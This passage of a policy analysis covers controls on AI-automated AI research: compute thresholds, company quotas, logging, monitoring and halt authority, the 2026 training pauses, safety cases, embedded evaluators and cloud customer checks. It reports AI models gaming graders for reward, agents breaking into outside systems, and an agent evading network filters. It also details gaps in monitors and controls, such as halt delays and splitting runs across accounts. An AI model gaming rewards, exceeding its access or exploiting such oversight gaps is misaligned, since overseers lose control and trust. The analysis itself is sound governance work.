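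*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines the loop's long-run behavior rather than its present strength. In its model, the loop lasts only if AI keeps taking over more research tasks and keeps needing less compute for the tasks it already does. The second condition is necessary because, with a fixed number of chips, using less compute per task is the only way to run more automated researchers. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, a share that Tadepalli says is not a probability. The need to keep reducing compute per task is the tighter constraint in 80% of them.

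Tadepalli concludes from this that policy could target efficiency. At the central estimate, cutting the return on efficiency research by about 6% would be enough to prevent a self-sustaining acceleration. Such a cut seems hard to enforce, because efficiency gains are ideas and code, which an inspector can't count. The obvious physical thing to control would be the compute that researchers use to test these ideas, but Tadepalli states that the model leaves it out.

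A threshold can also lose value quickly without lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which includes making training code run faster. Such gains may come in spurts because some have low ceilings. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. A spurt that ends after a tenfold gain would still bring the 10²⁶ model below the EU's threshold.

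### Barnett's case that some losses are permanent

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development even if they wanted to. Barnett, who works at MIRI, starts from a demanding regime in which states would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move large clusters into monitored data centres, restrict research that undermines the threshold, and let one another verify all of this. Existing models could keep running. The paper lists fifteen developments that could defeat such a regime and sorts them by how easily governments could reverse them.

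| Reversibility, in Barnett's judgement | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods, including models that improve by running longer; training or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing an autonomous one |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing or new chips; distributed training; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
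| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; company influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

Barnett counts any model that could substantially help to build a dangerous model as dangerous itself, so a model able to automate AI research belongs in the top row. Such a model could run on a few chips and improve training methods through inference alone, without a training run large enough to cross the threshold. Restrictions on human researchers, a fairly small group whom officials could interview, would then achieve much less. A government could not solve the problem by ordering the model deleted, because it could not prove to other states that every copy was gone. Limits would have to cover inference as well as training, and inference is far harder to police.

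The argument depends on a model being able to do the research, but current models still choose hypotheses badly. Barnett doesn't say how much automation would be enough, and admits that nobody knows how to measure it. These problems weaken the claim about timing more than the argument itself.

"Through inference alone" is the weakest step if taken literally. Suppose someone hides one server with eight H100s, running a model with 100 billion weights. At 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the server could produce at best about 16,000 tokens a second, enough for a great many agents to propose ideas at once. But running the thousand small experiments described earlier to test those ideas, at 10²¹ FLOP each, would keep the server busy for about ten years, with no time left to run the agents. Whether the hidden project is a threat depends on whether clever agents can manage with far fewer experiments, which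 is the question in dispute over σ.

The little direct evidence on this favours the sceptics. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing per run, while spending on human experts kept producing gains. The agents' results came from a single run on one problem, and better models may level off later. Still, if extra inference stops helping that soon, a model running on a few hidden chips will make little research progress.

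A weaker version of Barnett's claim still holds. Research doesn't need a run anywhere near 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can improve methods by combining inference with small experiments, without crossing any per-run threshold, and those with large clusters can do this on a very large scale.

Barnett makes a stronger case that verifiable deletion is an unsolved problem. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training spreads copies over many machines and saves checkpoints, and a developer could keep a copy more easily than an outsider could steal one. The paper bases its claim on how training works rather than on a test of a deletion procedure, but the reasoning is hard to fault because no inspection can prove that there isn't another drive holding a copy.

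How much this matters depends on the standard of proof. Rival states might want near-certainty. A regulator dealing with a domestic company could accept less and rely on logs, staff testimony and penalties for lying. Barnett concedes that the proposed measures are less useful to governments that would accept much lower assurance. A hidden copy is harmless until somebody runs it, and running it at a scale that speeds up research takes chips. So if deletion can't be verified, controlling chips becomes more important, and it can still work.

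### Which limits would still bind

A limit on single training runs would constrain the leading developers as long as the most capable models need the largest runs. It would not constrain research done through small experiments, and could even help it. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the number of useful experiments is research compute divided by the size of a frontier run. If a law froze the size of the run while a company's research compute tripled each year, the number of near-frontier experiments the company could run would also triple each year. It would then use them to get more capability out of a run of the permitted size.

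A limit on total experiment compute would constrain research if σ is low. If σ is high, a company could get around the limit by moving chips from experiments to inference and running more agents that reason longer about fewer tests. The EU, California and New York laws do not set such a limit.

A limit on inference for research would close that route, since inference supplies the automated labour. On its own, the limit would achieve little if σ is low, because labour would already be plentiful. It would also weaken over time. According to Tadepalli's preferred source, the inference compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by about 3.2x a year, so the same chips would support over three times as many automated researchers each year.

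Since nobody knows σ, the safest choice is to set one limit on total research compute, covering both experiments and inference. The production function has constant returns to scale, so halving both inputs halves research effort whether σ is 2 or 0.5. The company could still divide its allowance as it liked, but it could not gain by relabelling one use as the other. The limit would need to fall as efficiency improved, though slower growth in research effort would at least slow that improvement.

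A compute allowance suits the in-house case best, because one company owns the chips and has records of what they do. Even there, it is hard to tell research from the inference that serves paying customers on the same chips. A customer's agents could split their work between several providers, so that none saw the total. Agents acting without permission would ignore any allowance, though an owner who had to account for every chip-hour would be more likely to notice missing ones.

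Rules that lengthen the AI research cycle could slow progress even where a compute limit does not. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds that extra compute speeds up progress but does not determine whether improvements compound from one generation of models to the next. When they do compound and research is very fast, progress is limited by how long it takes to build each improvement into a successor model. If each gain produces 1.5 times its own size in the next cycle, a small advantage doubles in about ten months with a six-month cycle and in about twenty with a twelve-month one. A compulsory review before a new model joins the research would lengthen that cycle. The result comes from a simplified model with illustrative numbers, but it does not depend on an accurate FLOP count.

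## Controls inside a company whose models run its development

A developer that trains models on its own machines acts as customer, provider and monitor. A cloud company can ask who its customers are and what they use the machines for, but an in-house developer has no outside provider to ask those questions. Because the laws on internal use have the gaps described earlier, the company's own rules are the main restraint on its agents.

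### From permission to shutdown

Suppose again that an in-house agent runs a thousand small experiments and then starts a long post-training run. The company's earliest chance to stop any of this work is to refuse permission to launch it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, in which models work in sandboxes (sealed computing environments), then for employees, then for customers. A model needs a safety review before each advance. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. Such a review would cover the finished model but not the thousand experiments, which all happen within the research stage. An outsider could check that each review took place before the model advanced, but it would help more to compare a list of what agents may launch without asking with what they did launch.

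A compute quota limits how much compute an agent can use before it has to ask for more. The quota has to cover the agent's total use, because each experiment takes only about 700 chip-hours, and a cluster of 20,000 H100s could finish a thousand of them in a day and a half. Quotas are probably the easiest of these controls to build, since shared clusters commonly ration compute among human users this way, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) does not list them among its measures. An outsider could test a quota by adding up the chip-hours charged to every project and comparing the sum with what the cluster supplied. A large difference would point to unrecorded work. The comparison needs compute records, which Anthropic considers too commercially sensitive to publish (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

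If each agent has its own credentials, a company can establish afterwards which agent did what. If an agent works under an engineer's login, the records show only the engineer, and the agent can reach everything the engineer can. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI has reduced standing privileges, which are access that an account keeps even when its current task doesn't need it. Anthropic has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights, and its internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate. An outsider could check such controls by reading the list of accounts, or by watching a test agent try to start a run with a credential that shouldn't allow it. The test is better evidence, because the list shows only what the company intended.

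Agents should also be unable to alter the logs of their own work. OpenAI recommends keeping agent transcripts in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This stops an agent from editing a stored transcript, but it doesn't show whether the company stored them all. To check for gaps, an outsider would have to compare the transcripts with records from a separate system, such as the one that schedules jobs on the chips.

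People or automated systems also have to review the logs. At OpenAI, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Anthropic acknowledges that before July it mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had run.

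Human review is under the most strain. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were producing reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and graders that a model practises on, faster than the company's systems could vet them. Some reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Records would show that a person had reviewed each warning and made a decision, so an outsider would have to re-examine a sample of dismissed warnings to find the problem. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, as saying that Anthropic is moving toward a stage where Claude starts most agents and people "monitor by exception".

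The last control is the authority to halt a run. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That could leave an agent an hour, which is long enough to finish the small fine-tuning run described earlier, since it takes about forty minutes on 64 chips. An automatic halt would be quicker. Anthropic's new classifier blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's guidelines recommend something similar for training runs. An outsider could check either system by timing its response to an unannounced drill.

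### The training pauses of 2026

Both companies used their authority to halt during 2026, and Anthropic had already intervened in its training twice before the incidents of the summer.

| Company and date | Trigger | What it stopped or undid | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | A model was fooling its graders to earn rewards | Part of the Mythos Preview training run | Three days of training discarded |
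| Anthropic, April | Flawed environments, and some accidental training on the model's private reasoning | Changes to production training environments | About a month |
| OpenAI, summer | Its agents' July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
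| Anthropic, summer | Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models, and outside hacking tests | Several weeks for the environments |

Anthropic says its summer pause covered higher-risk environments, and most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August. This is narrower than the pause in training of unreleased models that Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes.

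After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. This pause got less attention but mattered more for AI-run training, because it took away in-house agents' means of writing code and running experiments. A pause in training alone leaves them free to do both. OpenAI later restored a more limited way to execute code and assessed jobs one by one before letting them resume. It said its safety and alignment work moved to the secured systems first.

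The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent in a training run got past the company's network filters. This pause covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models. By 23 October, the company was writing about resuming frontier training, in its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

The companies made all these decisions themselves, and Anthropic doesn't name the person or committee that ordered its pauses. The public evidence for the pauses also comes from the companies, though they would have little reason to invent an embarrassing and expensive delay. The pauses are good evidence that both companies can stop training after an incident, but weaker evidence that either would stop before one or while a competitor was catching up. Anthropic seems to agree, since it has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective" way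 for the industry to slow down together.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's 28 September proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls the standard an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of those industries.

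Its guidelines cover how a company trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Developers should clean up tasks that reward cheating, and should hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it. They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and halt further training if that rate reaches a set level. They should also have copies of the model from partway through training attack the sandbox, to find gaps before the model finds them unprompted.

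The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use inside or outside the company. This is a large omission for in-house research, because a trained model can still design its successor. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases and now also reviews models before internal use, which partly closes the gap. But its formal governance framework covers internal models only "in some cases", in OpenAI's words.

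A safety case also depends on the tests behind it and the people who judge it. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic had judged that argument good enough to publish, which is a strong reason to have outsiders read safety cases.

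OpenAI has since proposed that developers share a set of checks and pass each one before building a more capable model. The first would test how well people can monitor the model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, OpenAI has not decided what the threshold would be or how a developer would pass.

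### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September, Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for embedding evaluators. Outside testers have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which testing the model alone cannot reveal. The argument holds even though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, since it hopes to be an embedded evaluator itself.

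Anthropic's arrangement is the more developed. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams since October. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the withheld text. That right would have helped with METR's heavily redacted study of research speed, which Anthropic arranged separately. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The architecture presumably includes the number of weights. If so, METR could not use the 6ND rule to check a training run's size and would have to work from chip-hours.

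Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier of access would give evaluators more information and let them publish without approval.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the evaluators Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He thinks the terms may satisfy the weaker White House accord that the companies signed in September.

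Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, and two of them believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. METR has asked developers to allow private staff interviews, which would help only if employees trusted them to stay private.

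An embedded evaluator could carry out nearly all the checks suggested above, from sampling dismissed warnings to timing a halt. But the company chooses the evaluator and can end the arrangement. The terms Anthropic has announced cover access and publication but not the power to stop a run.

### Testing whether staff understand the work

Evaluators can inspect a company's systems and documents without learning whether the people who approve them understand them. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether staff understand the research that AI produces for them. Auditors choose a contribution, such as a new training method or a completed set of experiments, and study its code, results and history without telling the people responsible. They then question those people at short notice in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, similar to the oral examination of a thesis.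 Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to answer questions.

Passing requires that at least one person present can thoroughly answer any question about the design, code and process, and shows due consideration of the findings. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the field can. A gap in understanding a less important part results in a conditional pass with a deadline. A serious gap in an important part is a failure, and the company must pause every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the staff can show they understand it. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

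In the running example, the thousand experiments would count as one contribution, and whoever accepted the results would have to explain why the AI's chosen method won. That explanation could also matter legally, because the EU exempts experiments only if their lessons reached the model through humans.

A company can find a widespread problem with a small number of audits. If a share p of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits catch at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching one. If one in twenty would fail, 17 audits have only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore let auditors also pick contributions that show warning signs, such as a very quick approval.

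Their evidence that understanding is slipping comes from code reviews at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on code with detectable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Very roughly, these figures together suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. That fits the idea that human attention is fixed while output grows. But people comment for many reasons, commercial developers may review differently, and the share of non-AI changes that got any human review held steady at about 80%. The data are therefore stronger evidence of thinner review than of lost understanding.

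Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit, so its grading rules are untested. Auditors who depend on a company for access may hesitate to fail it, and the company's own research leaders would have to enforce a failure. Even a genuine pass shows only that somebody understands the work, not that the work is safe. Still, the audit is the only proposal here that would expose a person who approves everything without reading it.

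### Measuring automation and oversight

Audits sample only a few pieces of work, so companies also need measurements that cover all of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics. Several track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by supplying better tools for checking. These metrics relate most closely to the controls above:

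| Control | Proposed metric | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to launch | List of what AI may do with and without human approval | Teams must keep it up to date |
| Compute quotas | Share of compute spent on each research activity | Someone must classify the use |
| Logs and monitoring | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that monitors catch | Doesn't measure how often agents would try unprompted |
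| Human review | Rate of defects in AI-produced work, by level of review | Defects surface late |
| Authority to halt | Number and severity of real attempts to subvert research | Companies must define an attempt |

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect data on the compute shares and subversion incidents confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Confidential reporting would address the objection that compute data are commercially sensitive. Bodkin and colleagues object that no metric says how much automation is too much. They are right, but a regulator could still learn a lot from seeing two figures change together, such as a rise in both the number of major decisions AI takes part in and the defects in its work.

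### Whether to restrict AI-assisted research at all

All these controls rest on the premise that a company may use AI to build AI if it does so carefully. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, argues that the law should continue to allow this. He works at OpenAI, which would lose much from a ban, but says he speaks only for himself. He would support laws against letting AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight. But he sees today's practice as ordinary weak recursion, like using iron tools to make more iron, and thinks a ban would sacrifice advances in medicine and materials. It could also make AI less safe, since every leading developer relies on AI to monitor agents, defend its networks and study how models work.

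Ball's strongest argument is about safety work. A ban on AI-assisted research, read literally, would require both companies to switch off the classifiers they installed after the summer's incidents. It would be unfair to dismiss Ball as a lobbyist, because he also supports embedded evaluators, incident disclosure and audits of safety practices, all of which would bind his employer.

Weak recursion can, however, turn into strong recursion without anyone deciding that it should. METR sees "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", The Indian Express reports. METR found no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, though according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it has little confidence in that finding. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, goes much further and suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive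 self-improvement less than a year away, but that forecast relies heavily on one noisy trend. The possibility of an unplanned shift is enough to justify checks, because Ball wants humans to remain in control "in actual fact" and a company's word is poor evidence of that. Someone would have to check repeatedly, with more access than OpenAI's evaluators appear to have.

A workable rule would restrict particular arrangements instead of AI assistance in general. Jackson takes this approach in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards. One way to draw the line is by an agent's permissions. An agent that writes code for an engineer to launch seems routine, but the same agent would need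 much closer control if it could launch runs, raise its own quota and decide which results shape the next model.

Another option, which Bodkin and colleagues attribute to Lifland and colleagues, is a compulsory delay before a new model may join the research. Older models could keep monitoring and writing code in the meantime, so the delay would avoid most of the problems that Ball fears from a ban. Enforcing it would depend on the company's own records of which model did which work.

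## Customer checks on rented computing power

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a compute provider to establish who is renting its machines and, in stricter versions, what the customer wants them for. Banks have had such duties for decades, and most proposals for cloud computing borrow from the banking rules and share some of their problems.

### From sign-up to a large job

A company might open a cloud account, run small tests for a few weeks, and then rent 768 H100s for a year to pre-train a language model. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, this would cost about $17 million. A customer that size negotiates a contract, so the provider will probably have met its staff and checked its credit. The provider may have little more than an email address and a card number for a customer who rents eight chips for an afternoon.

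| Stage | What the provider can learn | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Name, address, company registration | Who ultimately owns or directs the company |
| Payment | Bank or card, country, credit record | Whose money it is, if an intermediary pays |
| Chip-hours | Number and type of chips, start and finish | What the chips computed |
| Network use | Volume of traffic between machines and to the outside | The contents, if the customer encrypts them |

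Billing records are more useful than identity documents for judging the size of a job. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* notes that providers already track each customer's compute to charge for it, and can cut off access at any stage. Multiplying chip-hours by the chips' peak speed gives an upper limit on the FLOP a customer could have used. Heavy, constant traffic among hundreds of chips suggests training, although other work can look similar.

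None of this shows the provider what the model is for. Reading the customer's code and data might, but contracts and privacy law restrict this. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) concludes that monitoring customers who run models on rented hardware might need advances in confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to the owner of the machine. It also doubts that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. A provider also sees only what customers rent from it. If the company in the example had rented another 768 chips from a competitor, neither provider would know about the other rental.

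### The American proposal of January 2024

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records of how they paid and where they connected from, and make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

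The proposal never became a binding rule. Its reporting duty came from Order 14110, which has since been revoked, and its identity checks came from an older order on foreign hackers. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cloud providers had no binding obligation as of June 2026 to verify their customers or share customer information with the government. CNAS thinks providers probably collect some of this information anyway, especially from large customers, but says this informal awareness is no substitute for structured reporting.

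Export law has introduced customer checks for particular chips and buyers. In May 2025, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, warned suppliers about cloud companies that train models for firms headquartered in China. Suppliers were to treat such training as a sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for licences to export certain chips to China. Among other conditions, the recipient must carry out "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

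### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to close this route and reaches data centres worldwide. The interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

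A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies headquartered in listed countries. These are Macau and about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers companies headquartered elsewhere if their ultimate parent is in a listed country.

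Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, so 758 H100s exceed the limit of 12,000,000 (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 223 B300s would also exceed it.

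At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s running for a year perform

758 × (9.895 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is close to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and just enough to pre-train the 120-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. But the American limit applies to the computing capacity a customer has at one time, while the EU threshold applies to the total compute used to train a model. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for eighteen months and use 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without reaching 12 million TPP.

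Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing one cluster among several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as sites connected physically or digitally so that they operate as a single pool. It is less clear whether the limit applies when a customer rents 400 chips from each of two unrelated providers and connects them with its own software. The sites might count as linked while the job runs, but neither provider could tell from its own records.

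Lawyers also describe the total differently. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) counts the access that all covered companies receive at a site, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to compute for *a* company, which suggests a separate total for each. If a data centre had ten Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each, WilmerHale's reading would give a total of 1,000 chips and Katten's would give 100 per customer. WilmerHale's reading would be harder to evade, because a company that split its work among several accounts at one site would not lower the total unless it also hid who owned them.

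### What suppliers have to ask

The rule requires a chip supplier to obtain information about a data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers. Holland & Knight explains that the licence duty also covers compute for a company elsewhere that trains models for, or supplies them to, a company in a listed country.

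In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, but a supplier that asks few questions can still try to plead ignorance. The new rule makes that much harder. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the agency presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This is the rule's best feature for enforcement, because officials do not have to prove what the supplier believed.

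If a data centre begins providing covered companies with compute above the limit after the chips arrive, the agency treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence. Whoever has the chips must get that licence, including an operator that had no part in importing them. Suppliers must warn recipients of this duty when they ship without a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

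Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious only for operators that want next year's chips. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify the prohibition these licences would exempt anyone from.

Recommender systems that only rank or suggest products and content are exempt, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption is uncertain, however. Katten notes that the rule's introduction says operators serving such systems need a licence after 90 days, and advises companies to confirm the exemption before relying on it.

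The text does not cover data centres inside the United States, since chips installed there have not left the country. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies are probably using American clouds too, though there is much less evidence. It suggests these companies have preferred other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. The new rule makes foreign data centres less attractive, so some of that demand could move to American ones, where the customer checks proposed in 2024 would have applied.

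The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that the agency used to advise that export controls did not cover the sale of computing capacity, and that the agency supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it wider authority. Congress has not passed the bill. The duties on companies that ship chips look more likely to hold up in court than the claim that a foreign operator needs a licence to change its customers. The agency also says that an older rule already required a licence where a covered company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's compute. It invites companies that broke that rule to report themselves, which will surprise those that relied on the earlier advice.

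For AI-run training, the rule's biggest limitation is that it depends on where a company and its parent have their headquarters. A company with no connection to a listed country could let its agents train a model of any size. The 64 H100s that the tax firm's agent rented had about one million TPP, a twelfth of the limit, so the firm could have rented them even if it were Chinese.

### Splitting a run among several accounts

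A customer can make a large job look like several small ones by splitting it among accounts or providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this compute structuring, after structuring in banking, where people split deposits to stay below a reporting limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that all of a provider's apparently separate customers might be working together. This assumption makes sense when checking whether a state is breaking a treaty, but acting on it would be very expensive for a commercial provider with thousands of ordinary customers.

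Resellers cause a simpler problem because they buy capacity in bulk and rent it out in smaller amounts, so a provider can have an accurate record of its customer without knowing who is using the chips. A front company with genuine registration papers can defeat an identity check as well as forged documents can. Providers can investigate ownership and payment, and Katten recommends contracts that prohibit resale to restricted users and allow audits and suspension. These measures make concealment harder but may not deter a government-backed buyer.

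In a June 2025 study, RAND, an American research institute, used game theory to examine how to detect large training runs in the cloud. In such a game, a developer chooses how to hide a run and an inspector chooses where to look, each considering what the other is likely to do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports an example from the study. Training BLOOM, an open-weight language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which a developer could in theory hide by splitting it into 58 runs of 10²² FLOP each.

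The example shows that a limit on individual jobs is easy to meet in principle. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could hide such a run in practice, because the 58 jobs must pass their results to one another to produce one model. If the jobs run one after another on 64 H100s, each takes about four and a half days and the whole series takes nearly nine months. If they run at the same time, the accounts have to exchange a lot of data, which providers may notice. BLOOM is also small by current standards, and hiding a run of 10²⁶ FLOP the same way would take 10,000 jobs.

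Splitting a run into more pieces also gives an inspector more chances to find one. If providers examined a random 5% of jobs of this size, the chance of examining at least one of the 58 would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁸, or about 95%. But a job of 10²² FLOP is legal, so the inspector would still have to connect it to the other 57. Shared owners, payments or software could link the jobs, as could a saved model that moves from one account to another. This seems feasible within one provider. If the jobs are spread across several, someone has to combine the providers' records, and no American regulator has a binding system for collecting them.

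### When an agent uses the account

Customer checks identify the account holder, not the software that decides to rent chips or start a training run. When the tax firm's agent logs in with the firm's credentials and pays with the firm's card, every detail the provider checks is correct, including the stated purpose of answering tax questions.

Agents also make evasion harder to recognise. A person rarely opens accounts with five providers for one small job, because the paperwork isn't worth it. An agent told to keep costs down might do so routinely, moving work to whichever provider is cheapest that hour. Splitting work across accounts would then be a normal way to save money, and inspectors who treated it as suspicious would raise many more false alarms.

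The simplest remedy is to hold the account holder responsible for whatever its agents do. This gives the enforcer a person or company to question and businesses a reason to supervise their agents before anything goes wrong. It works well for an established firm with assets and a reputation, but does little against a shell company that can disappear, and it comes too late if the goal is to stop a training run.

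Agents could also carry credentials that name the account holder, the model the agent runs on and what it may do. The provider would record which agent ordered which chips. It could then block one misbehaving agent without closing the whole account, and an investigator could see whether software or a person had started a run. But an agent, unlike a person, has no fixed identity, because its owner can copy it, change its instructions or replace its model within minutes. An agent built on an open-weight model can also use its owner's ordinary login instead of a credential. Credentials would therefore give providers much less information about dishonest customers than about honest ones, who could use them to keep track of their own software.

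Spending limits can be enforced without knowing who or what is placing the order. At $2.50 per chip-hour and 40% of peak speed, a dollar buys about 5.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on an H100. An agent limited to $10,000 a month could therefore use at most 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP each month. That is enough for five of the small experiments described earlier, but the agent would need well over a century to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a limit can stop a large run even if nobody is watching. It would not stop the tax firm's fine-tuning run, which used about 43 chip-hours and cost little more than $100. It would also allow more computing as chips became cheaper, and it would work only if it covered all of a customer's accounts.

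Of the three, spending limits seem the most useful default for AI-run training, with the account holder responsible for setting them. For larger jobs, a provider could require a person to approve any increase through a separate device or login that the agent can't use. The approval would not prove that the person understood the job, but it would prevent an agent from turning a $100 experiment into a $17 million one on its own, and make it hard for the account holder to claim later that nobody knew.

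### Privacy and the record of bank reporting

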